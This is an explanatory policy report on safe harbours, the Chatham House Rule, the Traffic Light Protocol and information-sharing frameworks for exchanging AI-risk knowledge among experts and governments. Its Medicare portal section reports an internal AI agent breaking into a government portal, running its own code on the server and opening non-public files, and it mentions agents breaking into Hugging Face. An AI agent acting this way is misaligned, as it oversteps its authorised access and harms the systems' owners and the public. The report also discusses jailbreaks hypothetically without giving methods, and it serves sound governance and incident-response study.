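# Safe harbours for confidential exchange on AI risks between experts and officials

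## What a protected exchange on AI risks is, and why experts hold back

Governments, AI companies and universities each know things about advanced AI systems that the others do not, such as which safety tests a model failed or how someone got past its safeguards. Much of this knowledge is secret, commercially valuable or embarrassing, so its holders tend to keep it to themselves. A protected exchange is a meeting or standing channel whose rules let people share such knowledge without suffering for it. Its central rule is a safe harbour, which protects people who share information under stated conditions from specified consequences of sharing it. Aviation and nuclear power had rules of this kind long before AI developers needed them.

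*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one organisation discovers a failure or attack, others often don't learn of it until it happens again. The paper drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important task in AI security. Some of its authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, so the ranking deserves slightly less weight, but the argument about repeated failures doesn't depend on it.

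### Four promises under one name

People use "safe harbour" for four different promises, often with only one in mind. Suppose a company scientist tells a closed international meeting that her firm's next model failed a safety test. Under non-attribution, her listeners may use what she told them but may not reveal that it came from her. Under a limit on passing information on, they may not share the news outside the meeting without her consent, so a ministry official in the room could not brief his colleagues unless she agreed. Under a use restriction, the information may be used only for named purposes, so a regulator who heard her may warn other developers but may not fine her firm based on what she said. The fourth promise is protection from other legal risks, such as competition law, which makes talks between rivals risky, or a later lawsuit by a customer.

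Non-attribution and limits on passing information on both protect an expert by keeping information from people who might harm her, so they offer little protection after a leak. A use restriction still protects her then, because it binds the regulator regardless of what the regulator learns, and so does a legal shield. But fewer people have the authority to make these stronger promises. Anyone who chairs a meeting can ask the guests not to name a speaker, but only a regulator can waive a fine, and usually only a legislature can set a statute aside. A promise from one country's regulator also leaves regulators in other countries free to act.

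In practice, a reporting system can also make one of these promises without another. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, treats reporters' anonymity and what happens after a report as separate design choices. A system can hide the reporter's identity and still punish the firm, or name everyone involved without punishing anyone.

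### Who is in the room

The people at such meetings are mostly company scientists, academics, diplomats and staff of AI institutes, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute that test advanced AI systems. The companies' fears are the best documented. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. Unclear law further discourages sharing, because a company that cannot tell what it may share has an easy reason to share nothing. Gekker and his co-authors also list antitrust rules and contracts as obstacles.

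A firm's employees have fears of their own. Former employees told a UK House of Commons committee about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A safe harbour that a regulator offers to the company does not protect a scientist from the company itself.

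Institute staff depend on the goodwill of the firms whose models they test. The UK institute has no legislation behind it, the same committee found, and relies on voluntary cooperation. Its staff therefore have reason to avoid saying anything abroad that a developer would resent, because the developer can refuse them access to its next model. Diplomats worry more that a passing remark will be taken as their government's position, or that a rival state will learn of a weakness they admit. Unofficial dialogues, in which influential people from rival states speak for themselves and not for their governments, exist partly so that remarks are not treated as official positions. Academics usually have no trade secrets at stake, but a secrecy rule can stop them from publishing their work. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to commercial models, so they too have an interest in staying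 on good terms with developers.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Whether a safe harbour makes sense depends on what kind of communication it protects. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of 12 May 2026 usefully separates three kinds that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, meant to help them learn before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority, usually from a company to government, that a defined kind of event has occurred, and the law normally requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, often under time pressure, and is mostly led by the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams.

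The Frontier Model Forum's brief argues that if taking part in a sharing forum exposes companies to reporting requirements, they "will rationally limit what they share". For example, a scientist might tell an official about a flaw she only half understands, and the company's lawyers would then have to ask whether a legal deadline had started to run. Next time, they would advise her to say nothing until the analysis was complete, when the warning would be least useful to anyone else.

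The warning is plausible, and it also suits the Forum's members, who would have to do the reporting. The dispute is sharper over near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit these better than mandatory reports, because a broad duty would make serious cases harder to spot and discourage early warnings. The Commons committee takes nearly the opposite view, and lists the absence of mandatory reporting of both incidents and near misses among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards.

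Part of the disagreement goes away if the duty to report depends on the event and not on whether a company has discussed it. A company required to report a break-in would have to do so whether or not it had told a forum, and describing a minor flaw in a forum would create no new duty. This keeps the Forum's separation and also stops a company from disclosing a serious incident in a friendly closed meeting and treating its obligations as met. Someone still has to decide whether the law should cover near misses at all.

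### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), OpenAI had an internal AI agent working on a question about medical spending. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own, and this one lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. There it found a way to run its own instructions on the server and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

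OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs that the company began when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company waited four more weeks, until 2.42 am on 10 September, to email an address that Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney with an apology, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian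 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the company as finding no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The delays on both sides are more instructive.

A named contact in each organisation would have removed some of them. The email went unnoticed for about a day and a half, and the vulnerable portal stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI sent it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notification, though it compiles other outlets' reporting and so deserves some caution. If that is right, the two sides had contact at the highest level and did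 not use it to report the vulnerability. Faster notification was possible, since by the time of the hearing OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

A promise of protection probably would not have shortened the four weeks at OpenAI by much. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon explains that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected, and says it has since learned to inform people even with partial information. That explanation does not involve fear of punishment, though an executive under questioning might not volunteer such a fear. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had also found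 no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. A missing procedure explains the delay at least as well as a missing safe harbour does. The Frontier Model Forum's advice that deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis fits this case only if a short first notice goes out before the analysis starts.

Protection also matters because a government that fails to detect a breach depends on companies coming forward, so it has to consider how it treats those that do. Australian systems had missed the intrusion, and Kwon agreed with the suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The parliamentary committee's final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises, recommends a use restriction that is not yet law. Companies would have to report potential unauthorised activity to certain authorities, and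 regulators could not use the contents of those reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise a company based on what they found.

Left alone, though, the two sides might have kept the matter private for longer. On 18 September the agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". A briefing for the minister the same day noted the media interest and described the incident as low impact, with no regulatory implications. Officials can have good reasons to coordinate an announcement, and Albanese did go public six days later. But most of what the public now knows, and most of the reform, came from outside the private channel. The open hearing drew the admission that the company's response "was not good enough". Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety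 checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October to recommend independent experts inside leading AI companies. On 10 November the government announced a regulator with power to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but withheld the full text of its own review. The emails and text messages were released on 23 November because a senator had asked for them.

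So the same incident is a reason for both a quick private notice at first and a public account afterwards. The two conflict only if the promise of confidentiality has no end date and no exceptions.

### A weakness that crosses borders

The Medicare case involved one company and one government, and nobody had to work out who the victim was. Exchange between countries is usually harder, and an invented example helps show why.

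An AI institute testing a company's unreleased model might find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that makes the model ignore its safeguards, and then discover that it also works on models made abroad. The institute would want to warn the developers abroad or their governments. It would hold three secrets: who found the jailbreak, whose model it was found in, and how it works. This scenario is plausible. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release, quotes a finding that the UK institute had identified several jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.

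The institute can decide for itself whether to reveal who found the weakness. The model's identity is the company's secret, because the company gave the institute access on the understanding that rivals would not hear of its failures. The details of how the weakness works are dangerous in anyone's hands, because it affects models that people already use. Those details are also the only one of the three secrets that developers abroad need to fix the weakness.

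Revealing one of these secrets can also reveal another. Anyone who learns which institute made the discovery, and knows which companies send it their models, can guess the developer. A detailed account of the method may also reveal the developer if it exploits a safeguard design that only one company uses.

None of the four promises is enough here on its own. Non-attribution hides the finder but does not stop the method from spreading. A limit on passing information on protects the method, but the warning is useless unless the foreign official who receives it can share it with engineers at a company. A use restriction could let those engineers fix their own models while forbidding them to advertise a rival's failure, but the institute would struggle to find out whether a foreign government had kept the method for its own attacks. A legal shield would have to work in at least two countries.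 Without one, a foreign developer that accepts the warning may have to report the flaw to its own regulator, so it may prefer not to receive the warning.

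## Rules against naming the speaker

The best-known rule against naming speakers is the Chatham House Rule. Participants in a meeting held under it are "free to use the information received", but they may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of any other participant. The Royal Institute of International Affairs, a London research institute known as Chatham House, adopted the Rule in 1927 and revised it in 1992 and 2002. The institute lets anyone use the Rule, so a ministry or a company can hold a meeting under it anywhere.

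An earlier version of the rule, given in the Royal Institute of International Affairs' *The Chatham House Rule* (2001), also barred people from mentioning that they had heard something at a meeting of the institute. The current text has no such clause, and the institute probably dropped it in the 2002 revision. A listener can now write that an expert gave a warning at a closed meeting in London last week, which gives readers a starting point for identifying the expert.

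The Rule does not limit who hears the information or what they do with it. If a company scientist tells a closed meeting that her firm's next model failed a safety test, anyone who heard her may tell a newspaper that an unreleased model has failed such a test. A competitor may then change its launch plans, and a regulator may start asking developers for their results, without breaking the Rule.

The Chatham House Rule forbids slightly more than naming the speaker. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a conference handout that sets out the Rule and answers common questions, warns against identifying who said what "either explicitly or implicitly". It also tells participants not to circulate the list of attendees to anyone who was not there.

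If someone breaks the Rule at one of Chatham House's own events, the institute's *Code of conduct* allows it to send a warning letter, bar the person from future events or, in serious cases, end a membership immediately. The institute takes no responsibility for breaches at events that others host. In 2001 it acknowledged that some organisations using the Rule had no sanctions, and that in those cases the Rule worked only if people saw it as morally binding. Most AI meetings that use the Rule are probably in that position. Their hosts can usually do no more than stop inviting the offender, though that may hurt in a field with few such meetings.

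Chatham House also advises hosts to read the Rule out in full or send it in advance, and to record in writing that it applies. The institute notes that it did not design the Rule to conflict with competition law. Rival developers who discuss launch dates under the Rule face the same legal risk as they would elsewhere.

### Off-the-record meetings and secret guest lists

When the Chatham House Rule is not strict enough, Chatham House suggests going off the record, which its code defines to mean that nobody may use the information for publication. This is much stricter for journalists, who can no longer write anything about what they heard. It does less to restrain officials, who seldom publish. Under that definition, an official could tell her ministry colleagues what a scientist had revealed, and even who had revealed it. An expert who fears a regulator more than a newspaper might therefore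 be safer under the Rule. Hosts who want to ban both publication and naming the speaker have to write down both restrictions, because people use "off the record" loosely and may later disagree about what they promised.

The Chatham House Rule already requires participants to keep the guest list secret. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, complains in *On the Chatham House Rule* that a significant number of the participants he asked did not know this. He admits to breaking this part of the Rule many times. Once he forwarded a logistics email to his wife so she would know what to pack for him, which showed the addresses of all the other participants. Another time he left a printed programme with the full list of names at the back in his luggage.

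Garrabrant argues that attendance is harder to hide than remarks. If a friend asks what someone told the meeting, a participant can reply that he isn't free to answer. If the friend asks whether he knows a particular person, and he met that person only at the meeting, refusing to answer reveals that the person was there. Garrabrant would therefore keep attendance secret only for people who opt in. He expects only one or two people at any event to do so, and concedes that opting in might single them out. More people might want secrecy at a meeting of American and Chinese experts than at the events he had in mind, which would weaken his case for changing the default.

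Hosts can also vary the rule by session. Under the AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy* (2024), the organisers record some sessions for the public and run others under the Chatham House Rule. This protects the talks that need it, but participants have to remember which session each remark came from.

### Pugwash and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Unofficial dialogues between rival states have relied on private discussion since the Cold War. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. About thirty met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and the meetings that followed became known as the Pugwash Conferences. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the conferences with influencing several arms-control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty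 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He has some reason to favour the format, since he co-founded the institute that hosted one of the AI dialogues modelled on such exchanges, but the conferences also received the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) reports that the Pugwash organisers thought freedom to speak without attribution was essential to the conferences' effectiveness. Whether closed meetings make people more candid is an empirical question, which the organisers' belief does not settle.

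Confidentiality did not protect Pugwash from politics. Some outsiders thought the conferences too friendly to communism, others too hostile, and both groups avoided ideas that came from them. Money from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism, damaged the conferences' standing in the United States. The Johnson administration kept its distance because it feared being attacked for dealing with communist stooges. None of this depended on what any particular scientist had said. People lost standing because they had attended, and a rule that hides only who said what cannot prevent that.

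The Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The dialogues took place in England in 2023, in Beijing in March 2024 and then in Venice. The scientists talk in private and then sign a public statement.

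In Beijing they agreed on red lines, such as a ban on developing AI systems that can copy themselves without human involvement or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they called on states to set up an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities. They also wanted developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines.

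Participants who sign a joint statement deliberately reveal that they attended. The public learns what the group agreed on, but not who proposed an idea or who had to be persuaded. A scientist can sign the conclusion and keep her doubts private. This format suits shared judgements. The Venice recommendations, which Gardels reproduces in full, name no company and report no test results. A text written for publication would be unlikely to do either, so these omissions don't show how much technical detail the scientists exchanged in private.

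### Advice to organisers

In October 2023, Guest, Aird and Heide wrote a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, mainly about unofficial dialogues that include people from American and Chinese institutions. They recommend a Chatham House norm so that people speak more freely and good proposals are less likely to become controversial because of who made them. They accept that confidentiality may reduce accountability, and think it might do more harm than good in other settings, such as meetings between governments.

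They are less sure about attendance lists. Hiding names lowers the political risk of attending and stops one controversial guest's reputation from affecting the others. But it also denies participants public credit for working on safety, and that credit may help them persuade others afterwards. As a compromise, they suggest publishing the names of those who gain from publicity, leaving out the others and stating that the list is partial.

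Guest and colleagues also suggest that organisers consider publishing a readout, a short public summary of the discussion. If people in each country learn that experts in the other are worried too, they may be less inclined to think that the other country won't match their precautions. A readout without names will probably attract less attention, so Guest and colleagues suggest at least describing the kinds of people who came.

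The 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, took a more open approach. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, invited journalists and later thought their presence had kept the conference from looking like a secretive group handing down conclusions. Guest and his co-authors suspect that this benefit usually matters less than frank discussion, but they suggest that organisers consider the Asilomar approach when a dialogue needs broad public legitimacy.

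The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence behind it. It draws on three earlier sets of meetings, handbooks about resolving violent conflict, and its authors' own experience, which they describe as limited for safety dialogues. They say their recommendations can have exceptions. Nobody has compared dialogues that followed the recommendations with dialogues that did not.

The Beijing and Venice meetings, which came after the guide, took the more public option on names and readouts. Both produced a statement, and the Venice hosts released a photograph of Bengio, Yao, Zhang and the computer scientist Stuart Russell together. This fits the guide's advice but does not show that the organisers were following it. Famous scientists also have the most to gain from publicity. A junior researcher at a state-backed laboratory might choose not to be named, and the partial list exists for people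 in that position.

### How listeners work out who spoke

After one event, Garrabrant told an acquaintance that "someone" had given a talk on a topic he found interesting. The acquaintance had already seen that talk, so the topic was enough to identify the speaker.

A participant can reveal who made a remark without stating the speaker's identity or affiliation. Suppose that 24 people attend a meeting and an outsider has the attendance list. With no other clue, the outsider has a 1 in 24 chance of picking the person who made a given remark. If a participant repeats a remark about the behaviour of an unreleased model, and only three people in the room had seen that model, the chance rises to 1 in 3. If the participant also mentions that the remark came up in the session on biological weapons, which only one of those three attended, the outsider can identify the speaker.

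A larger meeting would not help. If the hosts invite 48 people and the same three have seen the model, the chance of guessing the speaker starts at 1 in 48 and still ends at 1 in 3. The speaker's protection depends on how many people could have made the remark, and by definition few people know a technical secret.

A clue can do damage without being conclusive. If three people are equally likely to have made a remark, and it contains a phrase that one of them is four times as likely to use as each of the others, the chance that she was the speaker is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 2 in 3, which might be enough for an employer to act on.

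The same arithmetic gives a better reason for keeping guest lists secret than embarrassment about attending. Without the list, an outsider has to consider everyone who has seen the model. If that is 60 people across the company and its testers, the chance of guessing the speaker is 1 in 60, and publishing the list raises it to 1 in 3. The developer, however, knows which employees had access to the model and may well have approved their travel. If it sent one person to the meeting and then hears a remark that only its own staff could have made, it can identify the speaker without the list. A scientist who fears her employer therefore gets less protection from the Rule than one who fears the press.

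Opinions are much safer to share, because any of the 24 participants might have complained that companies test their models too late. The Rule therefore protects judgements better than facts, although officials at these meetings often need the facts more. A host can ask people to remove identifying details before they repeat anything, for instance by referring to "a recent model" instead of an unreleased one. This makes it harder for an outsider to identify the speaker, but it also gives less information to an engineer who wants to act on the remark.

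The advice on AI dialogues is also to avoid technical facts, for other reasons. Guest and colleagues suggest guidelines against sharing technical specifics, because institutions may refuse to send people who might give useful know-how to rivals. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues that surveyed and interviewed experts, found that near-term cooperation was most feasible in areas such as shared categories of risk, where nobody has to reveal sensitive details. A dialogue that keeps to such subjects can work well with non-attribution alone.

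The experts in that project also rated companies lowest of all the actors in AI governance, largely because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. This suggests a drawback of hiding affiliations, since an official who reads that "a participant" considers a safeguard adequate would want to know whether the participant works for the company that built it.

### Speakers who stand for a state

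The Rule lets people speak as individuals and express views that their organisations may not share. This helps academics and company scientists, who can plausibly hold views of their own. An official representing a government has much less room to express personal views. If she mentions weak safeguards in her country, listeners will treat the remark as information about that country, whatever rule the meeting follows.

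The Chatham House Rule keeps a speaker's name from outsiders, but an official might also want to hide a remark from the other delegations, who have already heard her make it. Each will want to report home, and a report that some government is worried about its safeguards is of little use unless it names the government. Guest and colleagues note that a Chatham House norm is unusual in official meetings between governments. The official talks on AI between the United States and China therefore need protections of another kind.

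In central banking, an official's words can count as his institution's. In May 2015 Benoît Cœuré, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, spoke about the bank's bond purchases at a dinner held under the Rule, with hedge-fund managers in the audience. The bank released the text only hours later, and currency, stock and bond markets moved when it did. His remarks were valuable because they came from him, and the Rule expressly allowed the diners to use them before the release.

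Even in unofficial dialogues, some participants are closer to their governments than others. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to be closer on average, as Soviet scientists at Pugwash were compared with the Americans. They think this may limit what Chinese participants can say and change how others interpret their remarks. An American academic may worry that the public will accuse her of helping an adversary, and secrecy towards the public protects her from that. A researcher at a state-funded laboratory may worry more about his own government's reaction. Guest and colleagues do not believe that organisers could, or should, hide attendance from governments, so his government will know that he went and can ask him or a colleague what he said.

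Hiding names does not keep governments out of the discussion. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes a strong case for exchanges led by scientists, but also warns that policymakers can co-opt independent experts, reframe their findings or blame them.

### The jailbreak under the Rule

In the hypothetical example of the jailbreak that crosses borders, the AI institute needs to keep the finder, the model and the method secret. If a member of its staff describes the jailbreak at a meeting under the Chatham House Rule, the Rule protects only the finder. Listeners must not reveal the speaker or the institute, but if few institutes had access to the model, others may still be able to identify them using the arithmetic above.

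The Rule does not protect the company unless someone from it is in the room, and even then it hides only that person's attendance. A listener may write that this company's model has this weakness without breaking the Rule's wording, because the company is not the speaker's affiliation. The Rule does not protect the method either, so a listener could publish the instructions.

Going off the record would stop the publication, but not stop an official from giving the method to her country's security service. Institute staff who understand this will probably describe the jailbreak only in general terms unless they can also control who receives the details, for example with a handling label, a mark showing how far a recipient may pass information on. Without that control, foreign engineers would learn that their models have a weakness but not how to fix it.

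## Rules on who may receive and pass on information

Computer security teams often have to warn one another about a weakness without helping anyone exploit it, which is the AI institute's difficulty with its jailbreak. Teams around the world do this with a set of handling labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. According to the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, such teams had been using the labels for nearly two decades. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains the standard, published a formal version in 2016 and replaced it with version 2.0 in August 2022.

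### The labels and who sets them

Version 2.0 has four labels, one of which also comes in a stricter form. Whoever sends the information chooses the label.

| Label | Whom a recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| RED | Nobody else. At a meeting, the information stays with the people present. |
| AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues in the same organisation who need to know. |
| AMBER | Colleagues and the organisation's clients, if they need to know. |
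| GREEN | Peers and partner organisations in the same community, but not through public channels. |
| CLEAR | Anyone. |

FIRST's standard, the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, lets senders add their own restrictions and makes them responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the label. A sender can give parts of a document different labels by marking where each label starts and stops, so one report can contain an AMBER account of a flaw and a GREEN summary of it.

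The standard defines clients as people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. The recipient may share AMBER information with clients so that they can protect themselves, but clients may not pass it on. CISA explains that if a client could send the information to its own security contractor on the same terms, the contractor could send it to other clients, and they to their contractors, until AMBER meant the same as GREEN. The first recipient is therefore supposed to change the mark to AMBER+STRICT before sending the information to a client.

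AMBER lets a government body share information more widely than the sender might expect. Under CISA's guide, a government cybersecurity team may share AMBER information with regional governments and national security partner agencies that need it. A foreign AI institute could reasonably read the label the same way. If the institute in the example sent its jailbreak abroad under AMBER, expecting only safety engineers to see it, the recipient might be allowed to give it to a security service, which AMBER+STRICT would forbid.

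CISA advises people in a discussion to assume that anything the speaker has not labelled is CLEAR, so a scientist who forgets to label a remark has in effect allowed listeners to share it with anyone. Hosts can set a default label for a whole event in the programme, and hosts of a confidential meeting on AI probably should. If the sender of GREEN information doesn't define the "community" that may receive it, recipients assume it means people who work in cybersecurity defence, a very large group that still omits many of the people who test AI models.

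Traffic Light Protocol labels do not keep speakers anonymous, but FIRST notes that hosts can combine them with the Chatham House Rule. A participant could then repeat a GREEN remark to colleagues at other institutes without naming the speaker, but could not give it to a newspaper.

The Traffic Light Protocol has no legal force. FIRST distinguishes it from a formal classification scheme and does not intend its labels to affect freedom-of-information laws. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits US agencies to follow the labels on cybersecurity information that others share voluntarily, but only "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". The stated reason is trust between partners.

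The standard contains no penalties. A team that ignores a label risks losing its partners' future warnings, which matters a great deal if it relies on them every week. An AI institute that received one foreign warning a year would have less to lose, so the labels may work less well between institutes until they exchange information regularly.

### Asking the originator

Each label gives recipients some permission in advance. Wider sharing falls under originator control, the rule that information may go further only with the consent of whoever supplied it. FIRST requires recipients to get explicit permission from the source before sharing more widely than the label allows.

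CISA describes three ways for a recipient to get permission to share information more widely than its label allows. The recipient can ask the originator each time, ask the originator to add a standing exception to the label, or sign an agreement that lists the people with whom it will share. One of CISA's sample exceptions allows recipients to pass information to the companies that provide their cybersecurity, with an optional ban on those companies using it for other clients. CISA also reminds originators that such a company may be from another country.

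Originator control, which requires recipients to get permission before passing information on, is safest when nothing is urgent. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email about a live weakness went unnoticed for a day and a half, and a request for permission could go unanswered just as long while attackers used the flaw. The rule also gives a veto to the party with the most to lose from sharing. A company that has admitted an embarrassing failure to an institute gains little from letting the institute warn its competitors. An agreement made in advance could reduce both problems, for example by treating silence after 48 hours as consent, but a company would have to accept that term before it knew what it would later want to hide.

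Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the originator is whoever sent the information, even if the information is about someone else. An institute that tests a company's model and writes up the results is the originator of that report and may label it GREEN. The company's protection has to come from the terms on which it gave the institute access.

### Deciding what to share in the first place

Handling labels apply only once someone has decided to share information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a framework for how the British and American institutes, then both called AI Safety Institutes, should make that decision. It was meant for sharing with the other members of what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes.

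The two institutes work in countries with leading AI companies, so they learn things that other members can't easily find out. Thurnherr sees reasons for them to share this information. If institutes agree on how to test models, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Sharing also builds trust and saves other institutes from repeating work. But companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares their secrets, and a leak could help rival states or criminals.

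If information seems useful to share, Thurnherr would ask whether it could include sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance research into AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. Each answer can be yes, no or unclear.

If both answers are no, the information falls in a tier she calls "no brainers", which the institutes should share by default. Her examples include lessons about running an institute, standards for testing models and estimating risks, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software such as the UK institute's Inspect platform.

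If at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes, the information falls into a "gray area" and the institutes should decide case by case. This tier includes early research results, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, test results for models already on the market, and detailed testing methods. Testing methods are sensitive because testers often need special techniques to draw out a dangerous ability, and someone could use the same techniques to misuse the model.

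If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the information is "high trust", and the institutes should not share it with the network for now, though they might share it with a particular ally. Thurnherr includes in this category reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results for unreleased models, access to those models, and trade secrets such as model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

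Information can change tiers over time. Results from tests on an unreleased model belong in the most restricted tier, but move to the middle tier once the company releases the model. An institute could therefore set an end date for the restriction when it receives the results.

The main weakness of Thurnherr's framework is that it considers benefits only at the start, to decide whether information is worth sharing at all. After that, a single yes to a risk question decides the outcome, however large the benefit. A jailbreak that works on models from several countries would help attackers if it leaked, so it falls into the most restricted tier, even though foreign developers need it urgently. The exception for allies doesn't help if the affected developer is in a rival state. Her suggestion for cyber incidents, that institutes might share a less detailed report, is more useful here.

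Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad, and that test results on one subject may be much more sensitive than results on another. She expects some of her assumptions to stop holding. For instance, if governments gain the power to demand information from companies, institutes will depend less on the companies' goodwill. The framework also leaves out some drawbacks of sharing, such as the staff time it takes and the danger that institutes all adopt the same methods and miss the same problems.

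*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the harder case of rivals such as the United States and China. Thurnherr co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check on her framework. The paper adds that a leading state may refuse to cooperate if its rival would gain more, and that safety research can improve capabilities. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and makes them both safer and more capable.

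Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues think this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. For AI, they think research on shared protocols and on ways to verify agreements is especially suitable for cooperation.

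### How the risk of a leak grows

Thurnherr notes that a leak becomes more likely as more people receive the information, but doesn't quantify the risk. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients would be 1 − 0.99^n. That chance is about 10% with 10 recipients and 33% with 40, passes 50% at 69, and reaches 86% with 193, the number of United Nations member states.

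The 1% is only an illustration, and real recipients differ. If ten recipients each have a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%, which is higher than with forty recipients at 1% each. If nine have a 1% chance and the tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of a leak is about 27%, so leaving out one careless recipient can matter more than keeping the group small.

Leaks are independent if one recipient's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely, but this is often not the case. Suppose that all ten recipients keep the secret on a shared server, and the only danger is a 1% chance that someone breaks into it. Each recipient still has a 1% chance of losing the secret, but they would all lose it together, so the chance of at least one leak is also 1%. If instead no two recipients ever leak the same secret, the chances add up to 10%. With ten recipients at 1% each,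 the true figure must lie between 1% and 10%, so the independent estimate of 9.6% is close to the worst case. With 193 recipients, the possible range is 1% to 100%, so the independent estimate of 86% is much less reliable.

The calculation can also understate the risk of a leak, because a recipient is often an organisation, which under AMBER+STRICT may brief all of its staff who need to know. If ten organisations each brief 20 people, and each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak is 87%, compared with 10% for ten individual recipients.

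The 1% chance that each recipient leaks may also rise as the group grows. In a group of three, the originator has a good chance of working out who leaked a secret, but in a group of 193 a leaker can hide more easily and so has less reason to be careful. The risk also builds up over time: if each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak among ten recipients over five years is about 40%. This is another reason to give secrets an end date, especially secrets about a weakness that engineers can fix.

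### Six companies and a list of permitted uses

The Frontier Model Forum chose a small group for its information-sharing agreement. In March 2025, all its member firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) voluntarily agreed to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent the previous year working with the firms' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and to set up legal protections, partly to comply with competition law. It had also tried a simpler approach, helping Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats.

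The agreement lets members share three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and information about who might be behind an attack. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities of a model that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or acting without human control.

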